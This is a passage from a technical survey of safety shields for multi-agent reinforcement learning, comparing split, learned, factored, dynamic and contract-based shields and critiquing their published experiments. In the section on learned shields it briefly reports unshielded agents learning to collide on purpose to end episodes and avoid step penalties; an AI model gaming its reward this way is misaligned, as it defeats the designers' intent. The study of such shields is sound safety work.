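The 2024 paper drops the requirement that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information. Its simpler method chooses one safe rectangle for each state of the model. The method then allows an agent, for each observation, only the actions that the chosen rectangles permit in every state that could produce that observation. It fails if this leaves an agent with no action for some observation.

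Whether the split fails can depend on the choice of rectangles. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, two agents must pick the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the chosen rectangles require agent 1 to pick action 0 in both states, agent 2 would have to pick 0 in the first and 1 in the second, which it can't do because it can't distinguish them. If the rectangles instead require agent 2 to always pick 0, agent 1 can pick 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so a shield exists.

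Trying all combinations of rectangles would take far too long, so Melcer and colleagues hand the choice to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula has three kinds of conditions:

- every state has one chosen rectangle
- if the chosen rectangle leaves out an agent's action, the agent's shield blocks that action for every observation that the state can produce
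- for every observation, each agent has at least one allowed action

The search considers only maximal rectangles, to which no action can be added without allowing an unsafe joint action. To list them, the algorithm starts with one rectangle containing all joint actions. Whenever a rectangle contains an unsafe joint action, the algorithm replaces that rectangle with smaller ones, one per agent, each made by removing that agent's part of the unsafe joint action. It then deletes any rectangle that lies inside another.

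This is the only step that favours permissiveness, and it does so only weakly. For the tray, the maximal rectangles are exactly the two results in the table above, and the solver accepts either. Permissiveness can also be lost after the solver chooses. Suppose agent 1 has the right of way on the bridge but cannot tell this state from another in which it must wait, so it has to wait in both. Agent 2 could then safely drive whenever it recognizes the bridge, but its shield blocks the move because the method does not enlarge the shields afterwards.

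As in the cart example, memory can make a shield more permissive. Melcer and colleagues tested this in the Flashlight task, where two agents cross a grid and must move at every step. They see only adjacent squares unless they switch on a light, which reveals everything within 5 units for one step and then has to recharge. The 2022 algorithm and the simpler method both fail on this task. The table shows average discounted returns over 10 runs on a 6 × 6 grid with random starts.

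| Recharge time | Split, no memory | Split, one step | Split, two steps | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 |

Splitting reduces permissiveness here, and the loss grows as the agents spend more time without information. With a recharge time of 6, two steps of memory recover most of the lost permissiveness. But they also increase the size of the formula from about 15,000 variables to 26 million, and the splitting time from under 0.1 seconds to four and a half minutes.

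Even in this task, the split shield sometimes scores higher than the monolithic shield. On a 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of 2, the split shield with one step of memory scored 57.2 ± 2.4 and the monolithic shield scored 16.9 ± 14.3. With a recharge time of 4, the split shield scored −55.1 and the monolithic shield scored 38.9.

Melcer and colleagues chose not to measure the shields in isolation because they considered successful training the purpose of a permissive shield. Without action counts, permissiveness has to be judged from the returns, which are a poor substitute. For example, in another task, which uses the gridworld maps but lets agents see each other only within 2 units, the SAT-based method scored 48.5 ± 7.4 on Pentagon with fixed starts, higher than the monolithic shield's 35.2 ± 8.6. The simpler method scored −2.4 ± 8.5.

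Melcer and colleagues see no reason other than chance for one splitting method to outperform the other when both succeed, yet this gap is 4.5 standard errors wide. The way they randomized the splitting may explain it. They intended each run to have a different shield, but the simpler method often failed when randomized, and in those cases they used one fixed shield. If many of the simpler method's 50 runs shared a shield with an unlucky right of way, the standard error understates the uncertainty. The arbitrary choices in splitting would then matter more for returns than the number of actions lost.

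The local shields of Yang and Yoshida show the opposite danger, that a shield which allows too much early on can later run out of safe actions. They compared a strict shield with a permissive one for agents moving at random on small grids with obstacles, and neither allowed any collisions. When two agents could see 2 cells away on a 4 × 4 grid, both reached their targets in 93% of runs with the permissive shield and 5% with the strict one. When three agents could see only 1 cell away, the permissive shield ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs. The strict shield never ran out, but agents using it almost never reached their targets.

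### Shields learned from experience

All of these methods need a model and a safety rule, but the method in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, needs neither. Its agents learn that a joint action was unsafe only after taking it, so the shield cannot guarantee safety, especially early in training. The method also assumes that all agents see the full state and that every state has a safe joint action, which rules out tasks with momentum.

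Each agent i has a neural network that gives each of its actions aᵢ a score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1 in state s. The shield allows the actions that score above 0.5. The scores are scaled so that each agent's best action always gets 1, which means that no agent is ever left without an action. For training, the method combines the scores into a prediction for the joint action a:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), smallest of the scores Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) )

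The target is 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. If F is low for an unsafe joint action, the smallest individual score must also be low, so at least one agent's shield blocks its part of the action. The extra network D handles safe joint actions that fall outside the rectangle. On the bridge with right of way for agent 1, the individual scores cover (0, 0) and (1, 0), and D covers (0, 1).

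D could also learn to recognize all safe joint actions by itself, and each agent's shield could then allow a single action without losing accuracy. To discourage this, Melcer and colleagues add a penalty whenever D marks as safe a joint action that the individual scores already cover. The penalty pushes D to leave more safe joint actions to the individual shields, but it does not directly reward larger rectangles. On the bridge, a shield that allows only (0, 0) fits the training targets practically as well as a right-of-way shield if D covers the other two safe joint actions.

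The learned shields reduced unsafe actions to zero per episode in tests on one gridworld map and in two kitchens of a cooking game, with 10 runs each. In the gridworld, shielded agents also earned more reward than unshielded agents, which at first learned to collide on purpose because a collision ended the episode and its step penalties. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, and Melcer and colleagues suspect that the shield was slightly too conservative. The tests did not include a monolithic shield, so they don't show how many actions were lost because the agents choose independently and how many because the networks learned the rule imperfectly.

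## Giving each region of the state space its own shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoid building a joint shield by dividing the map into regions. Their factored shield has one component per region, and each component checks the joint actions of the agents in its region. The component receives all their choices before any takes effect, so the joint actions it allows don't have to form a rectangle. If the single-lane bridge lies inside one region, the agents keep all three safe joint actions, but the shield loses permissiveness at the borders between regions.

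### Crossing a border

Suppose a corridor has six cells in a row, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. At each step, the algorithm works in three phases:

1. It assigns each agent to the shield for its current cell. If the agent's action might take it across a border, the algorithm assigns it to both shields, and the action becomes "leave" for the old shield and "join" for the new one.
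2. Each shield checks the joint action of its agents and replaces unsafe actions with a safe default, such as standing still.
3. An agent crosses the border only if both shields accept its request. If either shield rejects it, the agent takes the default action.

The shields run their checks at the same time, so the old shield has to decide before the new one's result is available. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore design each safety game to allow for the worst case, where an agent that asks to leave remains in its cell. This keeps the third phase safe, because the other agents in the region have already left room for an agent whose request fails.

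The same precaution blocks safe moves. Suppose two agents travel left in single file and have reached cells 4 and 5. With a monolithic shield, both can move at once, to cells 3 and 4. With the factored shield, the second agent has to wait one step, because the first might be turned back and still occupy cell 4. The wait leaves an empty cell between them, so the next border doesn't delay the second agent again. A third agent close behind would lose two steps. An agent also can't enter a cell that another agent is vacating across a different border, since that agent might be turned back too.

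The new shield may also lack information. In the paper's example, a shield's labels give the positions of agents inside its region and mark all others as "outside". These labels are enough in a corridor, which has one entrance. In a square block with several entrances, a shield with only these labels would have to reject an entering agent whenever another agent might be at any entrance.

How much this matters depends on the size of the regions. In a 3 × 3 block in the middle of a map, eight of the nine cells touch a border. In a 10 × 10 block, only 36 of the 100 cells do. But two agents have 10,000 joint positions in the larger block instead of 81, so synthesizing the shield takes more computation.

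### Two agents on four maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared the factored shield, using 3 × 3 regions, with a monolithic one on the gridworld maps that Melcer and colleagues later reused. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent mostly learns alone and takes the others into account only where necessary. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes in each of 10 runs. The figures are averages over 10 evaluation episodes, in which 5% of moves were still exploratory.

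| Map | Shortest route | Steps, monolithic | Steps, factored | Reward, monolithic | Reward, factored | Reward, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 93.85 | 93.74 | 89.53 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 | 88.96 |
| MIT | 18 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 73.94 | 37.96 | 30.38 |
| SUNY | 10 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 88.44 | 83.77 | 84.78 |

The factored shield led to longer routes on all four maps, by 0.3 to 2.1 steps. If the shields made no difference, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of the factored one being slower on all four. The size of the delay also fits the mechanism, since two agents that pass each other once would lose a step or two at a border. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues mention delays from switching shields as a reason for less optimal policies.

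They nevertheless describe the policies as similar in quality. That is reasonable for ISR and arguable for Pentagon and SUNY, but on MIT the reward falls by almost half. Blocked moves probably don't explain most of that fall. An ordinary step loses 1 point, so the 1.6 extra steps account for less than 2 of the 36 points, and the agents never collided. Hitting a wall loses 10 points, so each agent would have to hit walls about four more times per episode to account for the rest. Punishments for rejected actions could also explain it, if the reported reward includes them, as could a misprint.

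CQ-learning also did poorly on this map without a shield, earning only 30.38 and taking 43 steps, while independent Q-learning earned 77.33 in 21 steps. Melcer and colleagues' unshielded agents reached 72.8 on MIT after 2.5 million training steps. The 37.96 may therefore reflect unfinished learning more than lost permissiveness.

The table gives no standard errors, so a single bad run could explain the whole gap. It also doesn't show how many safe actions the factored shield blocked. Both shields existed for two agents, so one could have counted these actions by letting agents learn behind the factored shield and checking each rejected action against the monolithic one.

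ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesize a monolithic shield for these maps with more than two agents. They tested the factored shield, with 5 × 5 regions, on two navigation tasks in which four simulated particles were trained with MADDPG, a multi-agent deep learning algorithm. Over 20,000 training episodes, shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents collided 207 times in the first task, where their paths cross, and 14,419 times in the second, called "antipodal".

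Shielded and unshielded agents earned comparable rewards in the first task, but the unshielded agents earned more in the second. A collision reduced their reward by only 1 point, so driving through a crowded area could still increase their total. Any safe shield would have prevented this, and without a monolithic shield for comparison, it is unclear how much of the shielded agents' lower reward was due to the borders between regions.

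### Shields that merge when agents meet

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) aims to remove the border delays. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. The algorithm regularly groups the agents, for example by position, and gives each group a shared shield. Shields merge when agents approach each other, so the border disappears where it would cause a delay, and split again when the agents move apart, to save computation.

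In principle, this can avoid permissiveness loss altogether, because agents in different groups are too far apart to affect each other and each group's shield checks the group's full joint action. However, computation becomes a problem if all the agents gather in one place, since the merged shield then has to cover all of them.

Xiao and colleagues limit the safety game to k steps so that they can compute shields while the agents are running. The controller wins if nothing bad happens within those k steps. This amounts to stopping the elimination after k rounds, and it can make the shield too permissive. On the cart's track, "forward" in cell 1 can lead to a fall three steps later at the earliest, so a shield with k = 1 or k = 2 would allow it. A shield with k = 3 blocks it, as the monolithic shield does.

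A short lookahead therefore breaks the rule that a composed shield allows no more than the monolithic one. A sound shield has to block the additional actions, and in a simple count of allowed actions they could cancel out real losses elsewhere. On a grid where agents can always stand still, one step of lookahead is enough to avoid collisions within a group. The problem is more serious for agents with momentum, which need time to brake. Tests with up to 12 such agents and known dynamics had no collisions, so the lookahead was apparently long enough. When the shield relied on a learned model of the dynamics and the agents had no brake, the safety rate was above 90%, which is well short of a guarantee.

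The comparison with factored shielding used four agents on the gridworld maps, with 5 runs per setting. Both methods prevented all collisions. Agents with dynamic shields earned higher rewards and took fewer steps than agents with factored shields, and they eventually took about as few steps as unshielded agents. Removing the borders also removed most of the extra steps, which supports the view that the borders cause the delays.

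The full paper doesn't measure the remaining loss, because there was no monolithic shield for four agents. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)*, a short version of the same work by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, treats the unshielded learner's step count as the ground truth, but unshielded agents can take routes that every safe shield must block. The full paper also plots the highest reward and the smallest number of steps, and these best cases can hide occasional long delays.

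### A winning state lost between two rooms

Dividing the map also helps when a single robot can't observe its exact position. A shield for such a robot works on belief supports, which are sets of positions where the robot might be. A 6 × 6 map has about 69 billion possible belief supports, while a 3 × 3 room has 511.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) computes a winning region for each room. The robot must never hit an obstacle and must reach a goal with probability 1. The algorithm starts in the room that contains the goal. In each adjacent room, the target is then a border position from which the robot can win in the next room. The algorithm continues until nothing changes.

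The result can be smaller than the monolithic winning region, as one of their examples shows. Four cells A, B, C and D lie in a row from west to east, with A and B in one room and C and D in the next. A move takes the robot one cell forward with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. From D, the robot can safely reach the goal. From C, obstacles force it to move west, back to B or A. From B, a move east reaches D with probability 0.2. If the robot keeps going back and forth, it reaches D with probability 1, so C is in the monolithic winning region.

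The room-by-room algorithm never adds C, because it can add B only if C is already winning, and C only if A and B already are. The shield therefore blocks any action that might take the robot to C.

This loss comes from the goal. If the rule were purely about safety and the robot knew its position, an engineer could start with all cells and remove losing ones room by room, updating the borders after each round. Cells that depend on each other would stay in, and the result would be exactly W because the order of removal doesn't matter.

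Sheng and colleagues tested both shields with a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move. The planner can either check only the next action against the shield or check every simulated step. These are the average returns over 10 runs for the six models where both shields could be computed:

| Model | Next action, monolithic | Next action, factored | Every step, monolithic | Every step, factored |
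|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 929.9 | 921.7 | 968.1 | 968.7 |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 977.1 | 962.9 | 980.1 | 979.8 |
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 944.0 | 939.3 | 962.0 | 964.0 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 795.9 | 912.8 | 939.9 | 917.8 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | −261.6 | −259.6 | 904.5 | 760.8 |
| Rock sampling, 6 × 6 | 492.6 | 840.6 | 1,020.9 | 1,062.3 |

The factored shield has the higher return in six of the twelve comparisons, once by 348 points. A smaller winning region can't help an ideal planner, so the differences must come largely from chance or from the planner's limited search. Sheng and colleagues don't report the sizes of the winning regions, which would have shown whether the factored shield lost any states. For three larger models, the monolithic computation exceeded its one-hour limit, while the factored one finished even on a model with 1.2 million states.

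### Intersecting the shields of several regions

If the robot might be in either of two regions, the sub-shields for both regions apply. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) give each sub-shield the possible positions that lie in its region. The robot may take only actions that all the sub-shields allow. Each region's model also includes the states just across its border, where the local game ends.

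This construction can be too strict because a sub-shield has to account for every way the agent might have entered its region. It can also be too permissive, partly because intersecting separate shields can lead to dead ends, as with the robot in the hall. Another cause is that a state across the border counts as an acceptable end point unless it is itself unsafe, even if the agent can't stay safe from there. If the cart's track were divided between cells 1 and 2, the first sub-shield would allow "forward" in cell 1, even though no command would be safe in cell 2. Carr and colleagues prove that no run allowed by the shield enters an unsafe state, but not that an allowed action always remains.

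The table shows a clear saving in computation. It lists the number of states in the whole model and in a submodel, and the total synthesis time for each approach. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours.

| Task | States, whole model | Time, one shield | States, submodel | Time, sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
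| Obstacle(20) | 401 | over limit | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | over limit | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | over limit | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but their published state counts show a smaller gain. In the Intercept task, for example, the largest model solved with sub-shields has about five times as many states as the largest solved with a single shield.

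In the smaller tasks, they also compared how well agents learned. Neither kind of shield allowed any violations. During training, 90% of runs succeeded with a single shield, 75% with sub-shields, and 25% without a shield. The sub-shields therefore slowed learning somewhat compared with a single shield, but after training both reached 95% success, while unshielded agents reached 40%.

Carr and colleagues say learning is slower because the sub-shields are less effective at getting the agent to the goal during training. Each sub-shield only has to let the agent leave its region toward a connected one, so an agent could wander between regions until the episode ends after 100 steps. The slower learning may therefore come from sub-shields allowing too much rather than from lost permissiveness.

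Carr and colleagues chose their regions by hand, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did, but suggest choosing them automatically with spectral clustering, a method for dividing a graph into weakly connected parts. This would put the borders where few transitions cross them, which should make the combined shield less conservative.

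## Local shields that rely on promises from other agents

Shields for regions work only if the agents report their choices before acting. When agents can't communicate, an engineer can coordinate them in advance by assigning each agent a promise that the other agents' shields can rely on. A shield then doesn't have to guard against actions that other agents have promised not to take. This can restore safe actions that the shield would otherwise block, although each promise restricts the agent that makes it.

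### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in a fixed order, and each agent's shield may rely only on the promises of earlier agents. The shield for agent i takes three steps:

1. Delete from the full model every joint action that the most permissive shield for the earlier promises would block.
2. Reduce the model to the variables that agent i observes.
3. Solve the safety game for agent i's own promise in the reduced model.

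On the single-lane bridge, suppose both agents see the full state and promise not to collide. Agent 1 comes first and has no earlier promise to rely on, so its shield allows only 0. For agent 2, the first step deletes (1, 1), because agent 1's promise rules it out. All remaining joint actions are safe, so agent 2 may choose 0 or 1. The result is the right-of-way shield for agent 2, which keeps one more joint action than shields that are safe against any teammate.

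In the car platoon, the cars make their promises in order from back to front. A car in the middle has no safe shield without a promise from the car behind, which might otherwise hit it. The last car has nobody behind it, so it can promise to keep a safe gap to the car ahead without relying on another car's promise. The next car relies on that promise, so its model excludes collisions from behind and it only has to control the gap in front, which it can do by braking in time. The same argument applies to each car further forward. Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, so one shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, serves all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

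The promises remove only the danger from behind. A car's shield must still account for anything the car ahead might do, because that car comes later in the order. Each second, a car can brake, coast or accelerate, which changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 m/s, within limits of −10 and 20 m/s. Suppose two controlled cars drive at 10 m/s, 5 metres apart, and the lead car is 100 metres further ahead at the same speed. Each second, each gap changes by the average difference in speed over that second.

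If the rear car coasts for one second while the car ahead starts to brake, and both then brake as hard as they can, the gap shrinks by 20 metres before both are reversing at the same speed. The composed shield therefore lets the rear car coast only if the gap is more than 20 metres. At 5 metres the rear car must brake, which leaves 3 of the 9 joint actions. The monolithic shield allows all 9, because it can correct the speeds of both cars in the next step.

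This loss occurs where it matters most for the task, because each agent's cost is the sum of its gaps to the car ahead over 100 seconds. The agents should therefore drive as close together as they safely can.

### Ten tanks that may not run dry

A promise can also be stricter than the global rule, as in Brorholt and colleagues' other test case, a chemical plant. Ten production units with storage tanks pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. Each agent controls the flows into its own tank but cannot stop the flows out, and it sees only its own tank's level and a clock. The global rule requires every tank to stay below 50 litres. It also forbids units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, from ever running empty, but allows the other eight to do so.

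Unit 9 cannot keep this rule alone. Its external provider fills it through one pipe, but one consumer can draw from it through two. Every pipe carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second, so the tank can drain faster than the provider fills it. Other units must supply the rest, so they must promise not to run empty, and they depend in turn on the units that supply them. All ten units therefore promise to keep their levels above 0 and below 50 litres.

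Eight of the units must therefore avoid running empty, even though the global rule permits it. Units 1 to 3 buy their material from outside at fluctuating prices. When one of them is nearly empty, its shield makes it buy even at a high price, although units 9 and 10 may have plenty in stock. A monolithic shield would let the unit run empty and wait for a better price, as long as units 9 and 10 could still be supplied. A weaker promise, such as staying above 0 only while unit 9 is low, would require unit 1 to know the level of unit 9, which it can't observe. Some of the loss therefore comes from the limited observations, and the engineer could not remove it by choosing better promises.

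### Fast synthesis, unmeasured loss

Composing local shields takes much less computation than synthesizing a monolithic one. For the three-car platoon with the gap limit reduced to 50 metres, Brorholt and colleagues needed 78 minutes to synthesize the monolithic shield and 3 seconds for the composed one. For the plant, the composed shield took less than a second, and synthesizing a monolithic one was infeasible. They had both shields for the three-car platoon and could have counted the joint actions that the monolithic shield allows but the composed one blocks, but they compared only the synthesis times.

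The learning experiments used the ten-car platoon and the plant, with 10 repetitions. All the shielded learners in the table had the same composed shield. Lower costs are better.

| Learner | Shield | Platoon cost | Plant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Composed | 71,871 | not stated |
| One policy for all agents | Composed | slightly below random | 292 |
| Cascading learning | Composed | 26,435 | 172 |
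| MAPPO, best result | None | 16,854 | 291 |

Cascading learning trains the agents one at a time. It starts with an agent whose observations don't depend on what the others do, fixes that agent's policy, and moves on to an agent that depends only on those already trained. This works only if no two agents depend on each other, which the shield helps to ensure. Without a shield, a car's future depends on the car behind, which might hit it. The shield prevents that collision, so each car depends only on the cars ahead, and training runs from front to back, opposite to the order of the promises. Each agent trains under the same conditions it will meet when all the policies run together. However, each agent minimises only its own cost, so the total cost may not be the lowest possible.

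The drop from 71,871 to 26,435 shows how much cascading learning improves on random driving when both use the same composed shield. It doesn't measure permissiveness loss, because no learner used a monolithic shield. Even the central learner, which controls all the cars at once, used the composed shield.

The unshielded result is not a suitable baseline either. MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning algorithm, received a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. Its best policy had an average gap of about 19 metres, compared with about 29 for cascading learning, if the cost function adds one gap per car per second. Brorholt and colleagues found that its cars drove very close together despite the risk of a crash. Any safe shield would have prevented some of this driving. The 10-metre difference therefore includes the extra distance needed for safety, along with any loss from composition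 and any shortcomings of the learning method.

### Promises that rely on each other

A fixed order rules out agreements in which two agents each rely on the other, but simply dropping the order would be unsafe. On the bridge, agent 1's shield could let it drive because agent 2 has promised not to collide, and agent 2's shield could do the same because of agent 1's promise. Both agents would then drive and crash, even though each shield would have been correct if the other agent had kept its promise.

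Adalat and colleagues allow mutual reliance by checking the whole contract, meaning the set of promises from all the agents, at once. The check has four steps:

1. Confirm that the promises together imply the global rule.
2. Turn each promise into an automaton that tracks whether it has been broken, and add the automata's states to the state of the environment.
3. Run the elimination on these extended states. A state survives a round if no promise is broken there and it has a rectangle of joint actions that all lead to surviving states.
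4. Accept the contract if the starting state survives.

The shield then picks one surviving rectangle in each state and gives each agent its side of the rectangle as a mask. This avoids the circular mistake because the elimination checks every combination of actions that the masks allow. If all promises have held so far, they will still hold after the next joint action, whichever allowed actions the agents choose. On the bridge, masks that let both agents drive would allow (1, 1), so the elimination rules them out.

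If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1's mask can contain both actions, and the team keeps (1, 0), which earns more reward. But the check also produces a right-of-way shield when the agents promise only to follow the global rule, because a safe rectangle with two joint actions already exists. The extra promise only determines which agent gets the right of way. Without it, that depends on the tie-break between equally large rectangles, which might give it to the wrong agent.

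In Pressure Plate, each holder promises that once it reaches its plate, it will stay there until someone reaches the goal. The runner promises to satisfy the global rule. This contract isn't circular, because a holder can keep its promise whatever the runner does. The ordered method should therefore accept the contract too, with the holders first and the runner last.

The warehouse is a better example of mutual dependence because the rule there depends on both robots' moves in the same step. A joint check can still find compatible masks for the two robots.

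### Finding rectangles and contracts

Choosing the best rectangle is computationally hard. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, study laws that ban individual actions so that no forbidden joint action remains possible. When every agent has its own set of actions, the joint actions that such a law permits form a rectangle. They prove that finding a law with the fewest bans is NP-hard even if the agents act only once. In their example, each of three factories picks one of three days to discharge waste into a river, and the fish die if all three pick the same day. Of the 27 joint choices, 24 are safe.

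| Law | Days left for each factory | Bans | Joint choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every factory gets its own day | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| One factory stays away each day, in turn | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 8 |
| One factory stays away on two days, another on the third | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 |

At least three bans are needed, because each of the three forbidden outcomes needs its own. The last two laws have equally few bans but keep different numbers of joint choices, and the better of the two keeps only a third of the safe ones. This difference shows why Adalat and colleagues compare the product of the mask sizes when the sums are equal.

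Brorholt and colleagues write the promises by hand. Adalat and colleagues list candidate formulas for each agent, combine them into contracts and check the contracts one by one. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) computes contracts automatically for two players who take turns, so neither method is needed in that setting. Each player works out what it needs from the other, and the two exchange these requirements and adjust them until they are compatible. The resulting contract excludes no run that satisfies both players' goals, and the algorithm takes polynomial time.

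Turn-taking makes a lossless contract possible for safety rules because only one player chooses in each state, so the safe actions always form a rectangle. If the agents at the bridge moved in turn and saw each other's moves, agent 2 could drive whenever agent 1 had waited, and all three safe combinations would remain.

### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested their contracts in six environments with 15 variants of learning algorithms. They ran each setting for one million steps with each of three random seeds. The table shows how many contracts they examined, how many passed the check, and how many of the contracts kept for learning were stricter than the global rule.

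| Environment | Safety rule | Examined | Passed | Stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Keep gaps within limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | No deadlocked trains | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | Runner can always return | 2 | 1 | 1 |
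| Warehouse | Make way for loaded robots | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

In every environment except the warehouse, the search stopped at a preset limit, so it may have missed better contracts. In Pressure Plate, only one contract passed.

Ordinary per-agent shields, which have to be safe against any teammate, did not exist for the stated rule in Connector, Pressure Plate or the warehouse. Contracts made shields possible in all three. In the warehouse, no contract kept for learning was stricter than the global rule, so the robots needed no additional promises, and computing their masks together was enough.

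In the other three environments, agents with contracts earned more reward than ordinary shielded agents and came closer to a central learner behind a monolithic shield. The remaining difference doesn't isolate permissiveness loss, because the central learner also chooses all the agents' actions with one policy, while the agents with contracts learn independently. Adalat and colleagues present the rewards as curves, and with three runs per setting, the confidence intervals are rough at best.

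The choice of baseline also makes the contracts look better. The ordinary shields are the strictest kind in the bridge example. In that example, Melcer and colleagues' splitting algorithm keeps as many joint actions as a contract does, and it would be the natural baseline wherever a monolithic shield can be computed. In Pressure Plate, the ordinary shielded runner had to follow the stronger rule that keeps it out of both doorways. The improvement shows that the contract lets the runner through, but not how many other safe actions it keeps.

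### Choosing contracts by reward

Contracts that pass the check are all safe, but they can lead to very different rewards. Adalat and colleagues choose between them during training with a multi-armed bandit, a method for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the algorithm records their average team return. It tries every contract once and then picks the one with the highest score:

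score(C) = recent average return under C + β · √( log(1 + N) / N_C )

Here N_C is the number of blocks under contract C, N is the total over all contracts (counted as at least 1), and β sets how strongly the algorithm favours contracts it has rarely tried. After each block, earlier results lose 5% of their weight, because old returns become outdated as the agents learn. The contract changes only between episodes, so each episode has one complete safe shield throughout.

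The algorithm ignores the size of the masks. Adalat and colleagues argue against maximising cardinality permissiveness, the share of an agent's available actions that its mask allows, because a large mask may keep many worthless actions and exclude the combination with the highest reward. They also argue that a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn, because each agent has fewer possible teammate actions to adapt to.

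The bridge illustrates the first reason, since the two right-of-way shields have equally large masks but only one keeps the rewarded action. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second with two agents that start at opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid and want to swap places. Each earns 1 point for arriving, and a collision leaves both stuck with 0. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0, because the other might run into it. If both may move only clockwise, each arrives and earns 1 point. The law also forbids harmless moves, but it lets each agent plan as if it were alone.

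Fernandez and colleagues also point out that a law can be too strict. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour would keep cars from interfering with one another but leave little to gain from driving. They therefore compare laws by the reward each agent can count on when everyone obeys. This is the reward the agent could earn alone under the law, multiplied by the fraction it keeps when others are present. A stricter law tends to lower the reward an agent could earn alone but raise the fraction it keeps.

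The experiments of Adalat and colleagues do not isolate this effect. Their contracts and the ordinary shields differ in both which actions they allow and how many, so a higher reward could come from allowing a valuable action that the shields block rather than from easier learning. A direct test would compare two contracts that both allow the best policy but differ in how many other actions they allow.

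### When the best safe policy survives

Adalat and colleagues prove that contracts can preserve the best safe return without preserving all safe actions. Let π* be a safe policy that picks one joint action in each state and has the highest expected team return. Suppose a single contract in the library allows the action π* picks in every state that π* reaches. Then the best return achievable under any contract in the library equals that of π*. No contract can allow a higher return, because every policy it allows is safe, and the contract that allows π* achieves this maximum.

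The condition does not restrict the size of the masks. A contract that leaves each agent only one action in every state can meet it, as long as those are the actions of π*. Its masks are as small as possible, and its entropy rate is zero if the environment adds no uncertainty, yet it loses no return. A far more permissive contract fails the condition if it blocks a single action that π* needs.

Whether the condition can be met depends on what the promises can express. In the experiments, formulas were limited to a depth of 2, which is enough for "always wait" but not for "always wait one step after driving". An agent can make the second kind of promise only if the designer has already defined a suitable basic statement. The environments include many of these, such as "train 1 yields to train 2". The search for promises is automatic, but finding good ones still depends partly on the basic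 statements the designer defines.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training finds π*. The bandit scores each contract by the returns of agents that are still learning, so it may abandon one that would yield high returns only after longer training. In Level-Based Foraging, Adalat and colleagues set β to 0 to keep the algorithm from repeatedly returning to safe contracts in the library that had low rewards.

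## Effects of a stricter shield on exploration, learning speed and reward

A stricter shield can lower the best possible return or leave it unchanged. Agents may not reach the best return their shield permits during training, and a stricter shield can raise or lower the return they reach after a fixed amount of training.

### Lost optimum and learning error

Let best(X) be the highest expected return of any policy that shield X allows, and let reached(X) be the expected return after a fixed amount of training behind X. The difference is the learning error:

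error(X) = best(X) − reached(X)

Every policy that the composed shield C allows is also allowed by the monolithic shield M, so best(C) is at most best(M). The observed gap between the two shields then has two parts:

reached(M) − reached(C) = [best(M) − best(C)] + [error(C) − error(M)]

The first bracket is the lost optimum, which is never negative. The second is the difference in learning error, which can have either sign.

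Suppose that on the single-lane bridge only (1, 0) earns a reward, of 10 points, and that training produces the returns in the third column, which are invented for illustration.

| Shield | Best possible | Reached | Learning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Right of way for agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Right of way for agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

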